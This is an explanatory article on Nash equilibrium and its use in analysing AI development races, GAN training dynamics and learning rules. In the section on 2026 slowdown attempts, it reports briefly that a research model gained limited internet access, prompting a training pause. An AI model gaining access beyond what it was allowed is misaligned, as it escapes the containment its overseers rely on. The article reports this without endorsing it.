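# Nash equilibrium in the analysis of AI races, AI training and AI debate

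## What a Nash equilibrium is and what it leaves undecided

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each participant's result also depends on what others do. It is named after John Nash, who defined it in general form in 1950. Economists use it to study auctions and markets, and biologists use it to study competing populations. Writers on AI use it to argue that competing developers are stuck in a dangerous race, that training AI systems against each other leads to a useful end point, and that two AI systems arguing before a judge will do best by telling the truth.

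A game in this sense consists of a list of players, the strategies open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the other players are doing. In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Write sᵢ for the strategy of player i, s₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. The combination s is a Nash equilibrium if

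uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every player i and every alternative strategy tᵢ. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe this as an announcement test: if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, nobody would want to reconsider. The test covers only changes by a single player. An outcome can pass it and still be bad for everyone, and two players who moved together might both gain.

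### Three small games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell below is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Each player therefore defects whatever they expect the other to do. In the only equilibrium both get 1, though both would have got 3 by cooperating. Holt and Roth report that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first such game at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that Nash's equilibrium might predict behaviour badly. Their players often managed some cooperation, as have players in many experiments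 since. Holt and Roth still think the concept is useful here because it explains why that cooperation is so hard to maintain.

The stag hunt has a different structure. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both of them and pays 4 each. A hare pays 3 to anyone who goes after one, and a hunter who tries for the stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, since switching to hare would cost a hunter 1. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since switching to stag would cost 3. If the other hunter goes for stag with probability p, hunting stag pays 4p on average against a certain 3, so stag is the better choice only when p is at least 75%. A hunter who is 70% sure of a partner should take the hare, even though both of them would prefer the stag. (A third equilibrium sits exactly on the threshold, with each hunter choosing stag 75% of the time. It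 is precarious: if one hunter became slightly more likely to choose stag, the other's only best response would be stag every time.)

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a penny from the second if the sides match, and the second wins a penny from the first if they differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because the loser always wants to switch. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first earns on average 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. When q is above one half, the first player should always show heads, but then the second should switch to tails. The reverse happens when q is below one half. So q must be exactly one half in equilibrium, and the same reasoning applies to the first player. The only equilibrium is therefore a pair of mixed strategies, which are choices made at random with fixed probabilities,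 here 50/50. Each player then earns the same on average from heads as from tails, so the only reason to keep to 50/50 is that the opponent could exploit any other mix.

### Existence, and the special case of zero-sum games

Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) proved this, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave a simpler proof and a fuller theory. A game with infinitely many strategies may have no equilibrium. For example, none exists when two players each name a number and the larger number wins.

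The 1951 proof defines a way to adjust any combination of mixed strategies. For each player, the adjustment calculates how much each definite choice would gain over the player's current average, counts losses as zero, and shifts probability towards the choices with gains. The adjustment is continuous, meaning that small changes in the starting combination produce small changes in the result. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a solid, closed shape without holes into itself leaves at least one point where it was. The space of all mixed strategies has that kind of shape, so the adjustment leaves at least one combination unchanged. In that combination, each player uses some choice that does no better than their average. If any other choice had a gain, the adjustment would reduce the probability of this one. Its probability stays the same, so no player can gain by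 switching, which is the definition of an equilibrium. The proof shows that an equilibrium exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, already had a theory of their own. John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for them in 1928. If x and y are the two players' mixed strategies and u is the first player's payoff,

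maxₓ minᵧ u(x, y) = minᵧ maxₓ u(x, y) = v.

The left side is the most the first player can secure if the opponent makes the most damaging reply to x. The right side is the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first. By the theorem, the two sides are equal, and the amount v they share is called the value of the game. The first player's equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least v on average against any opponent, including an irrational one. In matching pennies the value is zero, and a player who mixes 50/50 breaks even on average whatever the other does. This guarantee does not extend to the stag hunt, where hunting stag is an equilibrium strategy but can still earn 0.

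All the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the same payoffs, as Nash noted in 1950 while warning that this need not hold for games in general. Any equilibrium strategy of one player also pairs with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so the two need not coordinate. These properties make zero-sum games attractive for training AI systems against each other. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff, but it may not exploit a weak opponent. In matching pennies, a player who randomizes 50/50 only breaks even on average against an opponent who always shows heads, while a more alert player would win every round. The guarantee also no longer holds once a third player joins or the two players have some interest in common.

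### Dominance, commitment and refinements

A dominant strategy is best whatever the other players do. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is dominant, so a player can choose it without predicting what the other will do. An equilibrium strategy only needs to be best against the strategies the others are playing. In the stag hunt, for example, hunting stag is best if the other player also hunts stag, but a mistake if the other hunts hare. Arguments that a strategy is dominant are therefore much stronger than arguments that it is part of an equilibrium, but they are also much rarer.

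Order of play matters too. In a Stackelberg equilibrium one player commits first and the other responds to that commitment. A hunter who visibly commits to the stag settles the stag hunt, because the other then does best to join. In the prisoner's dilemma commitment changes nothing, since the second player defects either way. Sometimes the committed outcome is not a Nash equilibrium at all:

| | Left | Right |
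|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the row player prefers Up whatever the column player does, so the column player chooses Left and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down, the column player prefers Right and the row player gets 2. The row player would then get 3 by switching to Up, so this outcome holds only if the commitment is binding.

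Some Nash equilibria look implausible. In one of Nash's examples from 1951, both players get 1 if both pick their first option, and both get 0 otherwise. Both picking the second option is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0. Game theorists have proposed many refinements to rule out such cases. Two are common in models that unfold over time. A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, which excludes threats that nobody would carry out. A Markov perfect equilibrium also requires strategies to depend only on the current state of play, not on the history behind it.

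### Several equilibria, and no assurance of reaching one

Refinements do not help with the stag hunt, because they rule out neither of its plain equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* sets out two criteria for choosing. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for everyone than the alternatives, and risk-dominant if it is the less risky choice for players who are unsure of each other. In a game like this one, with two players in identical positions, the risk-dominant choice is the one with the higher average payoff when the other player is equally likely to do either thing. Hunting stag then gives an average payoff of 2 and hunting hare gives 3. Stag is therefore payoff-dominant and hare is risk-dominant, so the two criteria select different equilibria.

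Evidence about which equilibrium people choose dates back to Nash's 1951 paper. It includes a game with two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. One pays 1 to the first player and 2 to the second, and the other pays 2 and 1, so neither is better for both. Nash reported that players in empirical tests tended towards the first, possibly because it is the safer one to aim for when a player has no idea what the other will do. If the players fail to coordinate, whoever aimed for the first equilibrium loses 1 and whoever aimed for the second loses 4. Players also use information that isn't in the payoffs. When experimenters asked people to name an English city and paid them for matching a stranger's answer, most chose London, an example of what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point.

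Suppose one hunter is 80% confident that the other will go for the stag and does the same, while the other is only 60% confident and takes the hare. Both act rationally on their beliefs, but their choices do not form an equilibrium, so rationality alone does not guarantee one. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions that do. In the simplest case, if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, the choices form an equilibrium. When two players do not know each other's choices, it is enough that both know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other expects of them. Their expectations then form the equilibrium, with each mixed strategy representing one player's uncertainty about what the other will do.

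Three or more players need more. They must share a common prior, so their beliefs differ only because their information differs. What each expects must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example of how equilibrium can fail without these conditions. Two players, Rowena and Colin, play matching pennies while a third, Matt, bets on the result. One bet pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ, and the other pays him 2 regardless. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each mix 50/50 independently, the first bet is worth 1.5, and Matt takes the safe 2. But Matt may believe that the coins will match three times in four, while still thinking each coin equally likely to show either side. The first bet is then worth 2.25 to him, so he takes it. The players are then not in equilibrium,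 even though all three are rational, agree about how each individual will behave, and know what the others expect.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by accident. But Aumann and Brandenburger show that the result no longer holds if any one of the conditions is dropped. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey of this literature, finds such results an unsatisfying justification for Nash equilibrium, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

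Holt and Roth point out that players can also reach an equilibrium by repeatedly adjusting to one another until their behaviour settles, which requires no deep reasoning, or by making an agreement that each has an interest in keeping if the others do. Neither route is certain to work. Holt and Roth report that behaviour in some laboratory games converges on the equilibrium quickly as players gain experience, but in others the equilibrium remains a poor predictor.

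There is also no known method that quickly finds a Nash equilibrium in every game. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium of a three-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, explains that PPAD problems are certain to have solutions because of a combinatorial principle: if one node in a network of one-way links has unequal numbers of links in and out, at least one other node must too. The task is to find another such node in a network far too large to write out. Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that if a laptop can't find a market's equilibrium, the market probably can't either.

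That hardness result concerns games in general and their worst cases. It does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, which can be solved efficiently with linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. For other two-player games, the Lemke–Howson algorithm appears to work well in practice. An approximate equilibrium, from which no player can gain more than a small stated amount by changing strategy, would often be enough, though Daskalakis and colleagues caution that it may be far from any exact one. The hardness result assumes that PPAD problems have no fast general solution, which is unproved. It does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the logic problem 3-SAT that supported many other hardness results until OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts the refutation.

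### Three questions for an equilibrium argument

An argument that relies on an equilibrium must first describe the right game, because small changes in the payoffs can change which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above an inspector takes 3 points from anyone who defects against a cooperator, so that the payoff for doing so falls from 5 to 2. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a player who defected from it would get 2 instead of 3. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium as well. The game is now a stag hunt, in which a player should cooperate if the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

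The second question is which equilibrium the players will play if the game has several. An argument that predicts a particular one, good or bad, needs a reason beyond the definition, such as a commitment or a record of past behaviour. The third question is whether and how the players reach an equilibrium. Calculation, agreement and gradual adjustment each require different things of the players, and Nash's theorem does not show that any particular players, human or artificial, can meet those requirements.

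## Are AI developers in a race that none can leave alone?

The argument that no developer can slow down alone usually starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by pressing ahead whatever its rivals do, so all press ahead and all end up worse off. Scott Alexander's well-known 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes traps like this. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all pollute, none earns anything. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700.

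Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every other owner would also gain $299 by disconnecting, however many have already done it. Polluting is therefore a dominant strategy, and in the only equilibrium all thousand farms pollute and earn nothing. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than the original $700, but none of them can get back to $700 by reconnecting alone.

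Alexander also describes a "dictatorless dystopia", an idea he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, including this one. Everyone hates the system but obeys it. This is also an equilibrium, but of a different kind of game. If nobody expected the others to enforce the rules, nobody would gain by taking the shocks, so a society without the shocks is also an equilibrium, and a better one for everybody. The citizens only need good reason to believe that the others will stop, whereas the fish farmers need someone to change the payoffs, for example with a fine of more than $299 for polluting. Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these two situations the developers are in.

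### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the race argument into an explicit model. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't mind which of them succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

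Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In a symmetric equilibrium all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to losing to a rival, is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

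se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The teams take full precautions if μ is at least e × n, the enmity between teams multiplied by the number of teams. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, safety is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%. With five teams and the same e and μ, the risk is 70%. With two teams and an enmity of only 0.5, there is no risk, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

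Information increases the risk in this model. If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the risk in the two-team example doubles to 50%. A team with capability x then chooses safety x/2, so even the strongest possible team is no more careful than every team was without this information, and weaker teams are less careful. If all capabilities are public, the risk is about 52%. The leader then sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1, because that is just low enough to make chasing it not worthwhile. When the teams are close, the leader takes hardly any precautions. Later work by Emery-Xu and co-authors qualifies the finding that information adds risk, so this model does not establish that secrecy is safer in general.

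Teams in this model cannot decide to wait. One of them always builds the AI, and they choose only how carefully to work. The model can explain why teams that are already racing take fewer precautions, but not why they would race if they all had the option to stop.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, adds that option. Let W be the value of winning with an AI that stays under control, q the chance that the winner loses control of it, and d the harm if that happens. If neither side builds, both get 0. If only one side builds, it gets (1 − q)W − qd on average. This is negative when q is above W/(W + d), so both sides waiting is then an equilibrium. If the rival builds, building is the better reply, because the chance of catastrophe is the same either way and the builder might win. The race is therefore a stag hunt when q is above the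 threshold and a prisoner's dilemma when q is below it.

The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is well above 50%, since building the AI and using it are the same act. A threshold that high follows only if catastrophe is less bad than victory is good. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10%.

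The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, but it affects how much each side must trust the other to wait. If q = 20%, d = 9W and losing is as bad as winning is good, waiting is the better choice when the rival is at least 44% likely to wait. If losing is three times as bad, the rival must be at least 62% likely to wait. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in 2024 that the fear of being left behind would make any arms control agreement unstable. His objection still applies in a stag hunt, because that fear may keep each side from trusting the other enough.

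Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed a race in which a single number decides which game the players are in. Two firms develop a technology for nine rounds on average, and the one that gets further wins a prize of 100. Unsafe development is faster and pays more each round, but an always-unsafe firm that wins or ties loses everything with probability p. For firms that keep to one policy throughout, the average payoffs to the row firm are:

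| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

At p = 0.3, an unsafe firm gets 85.1 against a safe rival and 47.6 against an unsafe one. Unsafe development is dominant, but both firms would prefer the 59 each they would get if both were safe, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.7, the unsafe firm's payoffs fall to 36.5 and 20.4. The game is then a stag hunt, and safety is the better choice if the rival is at least 40% likely to be safe. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a p of about 0.515. Above about 0.921, mutual safety is the only equilibrium.

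But the stag hunt depends on which strategies the firms can use. It changes if a firm may also start unsafe and then copy its rival's previous move. Against a rival that is always safe, such a firm takes one unsafe step, finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize at little risk. Unconditional safety is then no longer an equilibrium at any of the risk levels that Fernández Domingos and Han tested. At p = 0.6, only the unsafe equilibria remain. At p = 0.9, the only equilibrium is for both firms to start safe and then copy each other.

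### When the danger is shared

In that game the risk of ruin falls only on the firm that takes it, whereas the worry about advanced AI is that a disaster would hit everyone. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this case with two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, while the capability of a firm at full speed rises at speed 1. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. "Racing" means going at full speed at all times. "Pacing" means, roughly, that the leader stays at the threshold until the other firm catches up, and the two then advance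 together no faster than the threshold rises.

The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number summarising how dangerous it is to race from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms respond only to their current positions, and find three regions:

| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; lasting joint pacing is impossible |
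| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; constant racing is not an equilibrium |

The two cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Dropping from full speed to g reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α, but it regains (1 − g)β if its rival slows too. Between the cutoffs, the danger is great enough to justify slowing together but not alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this region runs from 0.5 to 1. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead holds at the threshold until its rival draws level, then races again. This earns the firm 0.3396 per unit of initial profit if the rival never slows, less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing throughout. But if the rival will start pacing once it has caught up, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety. For two firms that are level, pacing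 together is worth 0.4 and racing together about 0.345.

Above the upper cutoff, the leader gains from slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does. A rival that also stands to lose everything has its own reason to match a slowdown, so self-interested firms can slow down without a government forcing them. But if safety research is far enough behind, the leader races forever even under the pacing strategy, because it would lose too much by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate the real hazard, so we can't tell from their cutoffs which region today's companies are in.

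Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. If a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a delay L, it can race unnoticed during that delay and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. When the hazard would justify slowing together but never slowing alone, firms can sustain a slower pace only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by letting outside evaluators monitor their internal models. Being observed deters a firm from racing because its rival can respond. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests the opposite advice because each team in its model chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what it later observes.

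Other models in which a catastrophe would hurt both sides have bleaker results. In the "suicide region" model, each side compares building first with letting its rival build first. The catastrophe would hurt it equally either way, so only the prize affects its choice, and both sides build even when they expect to lose by it. The risk of doom drops out in the same way in the stag hunt above once the rival is certain to build. RAND's model can also produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side prefers to build even when the other holds back. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a rival's restraint is a real possibility. Holding back doesn't reduce the danger if the rival will build regardless and at the same risk, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can watch each other, and joint restraint keeps the danger down.

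### People and language models in the same race

There is little evidence on how players behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han ran one as an experiment with people they recruited online, 340 of whom finished. In each round, the two players in a pair chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Only players who won or tied risked ruin. Their risk rose with their share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

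From the second round onwards, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. The preregistered comparison, between 60% and 90%, showed no difference. The higher figure at 10% is hard to interpret because that group was added later and 69% of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The gap in Unsafe choices is also not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

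In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an evolutionary version of the game, in which players imitate successful strategies. At its main setting, this model predicts 99%, 98% and 2% unsafe play at the three risk levels. People were much more careful than the model predicts when the risk was low and much more reckless when it was high.

Their rival's last move better predicted what players did. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had made one. The effect in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, has weaker support. After a round in which both players had been safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was only just significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Both results come from exploratory analyses. The prize was only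 £2, and no player could ruin anyone else, so the experiment doesn't test whether a shared danger makes people hold back.

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Most of the models also kept to a few patterns of play, while people's choices varied widely. A simulated AI race would therefore suggest that developers usually act safely if it used GPT-5-nano, and usually act unsafely if it used Gemini.

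It is also unclear how well such models follow the game. Pham and colleagues separately checked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. They did not report the same check for the models above. For now, these results are better evidence about how particular models respond to a prompt than about what competing developers would do.

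### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would require. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

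Public support of this kind is weak evidence that a company would slow down. In both versions of the experimental race, an unsafe firm does better against a safe rival than against an unsafe one. Even at p = 0.7, it gets 36.5 instead of 20.4. A company that intends to race therefore has a reason to praise restraint too. The letter is better evidence of what the companies' own staff think is needed, since they asked for international action and not just for their employers to stop.

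OpenAI said in its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. So a leading developer can stop briefly without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI was responding to a failure in its own containment, and eleven days is too short to show whether a competitor would use a longer pause to gain a lasting lead.

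On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and require proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Because the plan is for companies to slow down together, it is little evidence that OpenAI would hold back if others refused. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A shared measure could give each company some assurance about the others, but only if it also covered unreleased models.

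## Do the players reach an equilibrium? Gradient training and ideal reasoners

Much of the argument about the race between AI companies is over which game they are in, because nobody wrote down the payoffs. Engineers who train AI systems against each other choose the payoffs themselves, so the harder question for them is whether training leads to an equilibrium. The best-studied case is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014).

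A GAN is a pair of neural networks. The generator G turns random noise z into fake data, such as images. The discriminator D takes a data point x, real or fake, and outputs a probability that it is real. The two networks play a zero-sum game:

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term averages over real data and is high when D gives real data a high probability. The second averages over fakes and is high when D gives fakes a low probability. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)), where p_data and p_G measure how common x is among real data and among fakes. If fakes like x are three times as common as real examples, the best output is 1/4. When the fakes match the data exactly, the best output is 1/2 everywhere, and the two networks are in equilibrium. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that matching the data exactly is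 the best any generator can do against a discriminator that always responds optimally.

They also proved that training reaches this equilibrium if the discriminator becomes optimal at every step and each update changes the generator's distribution directly. Real training meets neither condition, because it alternates small changes to the parameters of two networks. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that the proof relies on a convexity property that does not hold when training updates parameters.

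### Why gradient steps can miss

A much simpler game shows what can go wrong. One player picks a number x and wants xy to be as low as possible, while the other picks y and wants xy to be as high as possible. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because if either number weren't zero, the other player could gain by moving further. In gradient training, each player moves a little in the direction that improves its own payoff at the current point. With a step size of 0.1, each step changes x by −0.1y and y by 0.1x.

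The players start at (1, 0), move to (1, 0.1) on the first step and to (0.99, 0.2) on the second. Every step multiplies their squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, so they spiral outwards, from a distance of 1 at the start to about 1.64 after 100 steps. With smaller steps they still spiral outwards, but more slowly.

The extragradient method fixes this by having each player take a trial step, compute the gradient there, then return and use that gradient for the real step. From (1, 0), the trial point is (1, 0.1), and the real step leads to (0.99, 0.1). Each step now multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 0.9901, so after 100 steps the players are about 0.61 from it.

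Plain gradient steps can converge here without any such addition if some of the steps go backwards, as Shugart and Altschuler showed in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (2025). Researchers had long believed this was impossible. In this game, x takes a normal step while y takes a backward one, and then they swap. From (1, 0), the players move to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, 0). After 100 steps they are about 0.605 from the equilibrium, slightly closer than with extragradient steps, which need twice as many gradient calculations. Shugart and Altschuler proved that a related schedule works whenever the payoff is bowl-shaped for the player minimising it and dome-shaped for the player maximising it. The payoffs of a GAN generally do not have that shape in the networks' parameters.

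### What happened to GANs

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the same circling in about the smallest GAN possible. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its fakes at a point x, and the discriminator scores each point with a linear function of slope y. Near the equilibrium, this GAN behaves like the game xy. When the fakes reach 0, nothing makes the discriminator flatten its slope, so the generator keeps following the slope and moves them past 0.

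The remedy is a gradient penalty, which increases the discriminator's loss when it has a steep slope at the data. If we add y²/2 to the second player's loss in the game xy, the equilibrium stays at (0, 0), but 100 plain steps of size 0.1 now end less than 0.01 away from it. Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalties of this kind make GAN training converge if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

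That result assumes there is an equilibrium to converge to. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) shows that there may be none if the generator cannot reproduce the data. In one example, the real data follow a bell curve and the generator can only make narrower bell curves. If it makes the widest one it can, centred correctly, the discriminator's best response is to give higher scores to points further from the centre, since the real data are more spread out. But the generator can then gain by moving all its fakes far to one side, and the discriminator has to change again, so no pair of definite choices is stable. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that an approximate equilibrium does exist if the generator can mix several networks at random. In that equilibrium, the discriminator can do little better than guess.

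Farnia and Ozdaglar also tested whether successful GANs were at an equilibrium. They trained three standard types of GAN on two sets of images, then froze each discriminator and kept training the generator alone. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have improved its payoff. In all six cases, its payoff improved quickly while its images got much worse. The GANs were therefore not at an equilibrium when they produced good images, and the quality of those images depended on the discriminator continuing to respond.

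Training has become more reliable since then. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) changed the objective so that the discriminator compares each fake with a real example, and combined this with gradient penalties. This let them drop the tricks that earlier GANs relied on. One of their experiments shows that a guarantee of convergence from nearby starting points may not help much in practice. Their convergence proof needs only a penalty on real images, but training with that penalty alone diverged early on. When they also penalized fakes, training was stable and the generator produced all 1,000 kinds of image in the test data.

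GANs are also competitive again, though not the best. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a common measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2026) reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet with a GAN that makes each image in a single step. Two other single-step methods did better that year. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reached 1.29, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) got below 1.1. The second method trains its generator on fixed targets, so it avoids having an opponent that changes during training.

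None of this shows that modern GANs reach an equilibrium. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used adversarial training alone to turn large text-to-image models, which normally need many steps per image, into single-step generators. Their discriminator receives a random mixture of each image's features. When they kept the same mixture throughout training, image quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly declined. The discriminator's scores for real images stayed about 5 points above its scores for fakes, though the gap would be zero if the two distributions matched. The gap almost disappeared when they drew a new mixture, which suggests that the two networks had adapted to the old one. Redrawing the mixture periodically produced lasting improvement.

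### A limit on learning rules

Nash's own proof uses an adjustment that leaves equilibria unchanged, but players who apply it repeatedly can cycle instead of settling. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) showed that the problem is not limited to this rule. In some games, no learning rule has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run outcomes if it is deterministic, depends only on the players' current strategies and changes smoothly with them. From some starting points, the players cycle, settle somewhere else or leave an equilibrium they had reached.

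The proof uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop. The space of all strategies has no hole, so a continuous rule cannot draw all of it onto that loop, just as nobody can pull a drumskin onto its rim without tearing it. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), gives a similar result for approximate equilibria, which covers a range of games near this one. It also notes that the theorem does not cover rules with randomness or memory, and that some random rules do converge to approximate equilibria.

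*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains why the theorem is weaker than it sounds. Loops of equilibria arise only from numerical coincidences in the payoffs, so almost all games lack them. The theorem also uses a strong definition of convergence. Under a weaker one, the trivial rule of picking one equilibrium and moving straight towards it converges in every game. But the players would have to compute that equilibrium first, and there is no known fast way to do so in general. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no rule can avoid this obstacle: if a rule always converged and each of its steps were quick to compute, every problem in the class PPAD would have a fast solution. They proved this for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is open.

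### Where training works better

An equilibrium is easier to find in two-player zero-sum games, because the players' average behaviour can approach one even if their current behaviour does not. In the game xy, the players are 1.64 from the equilibrium after 100 plain gradient steps, but their average position over those steps is about 0.26 from it.

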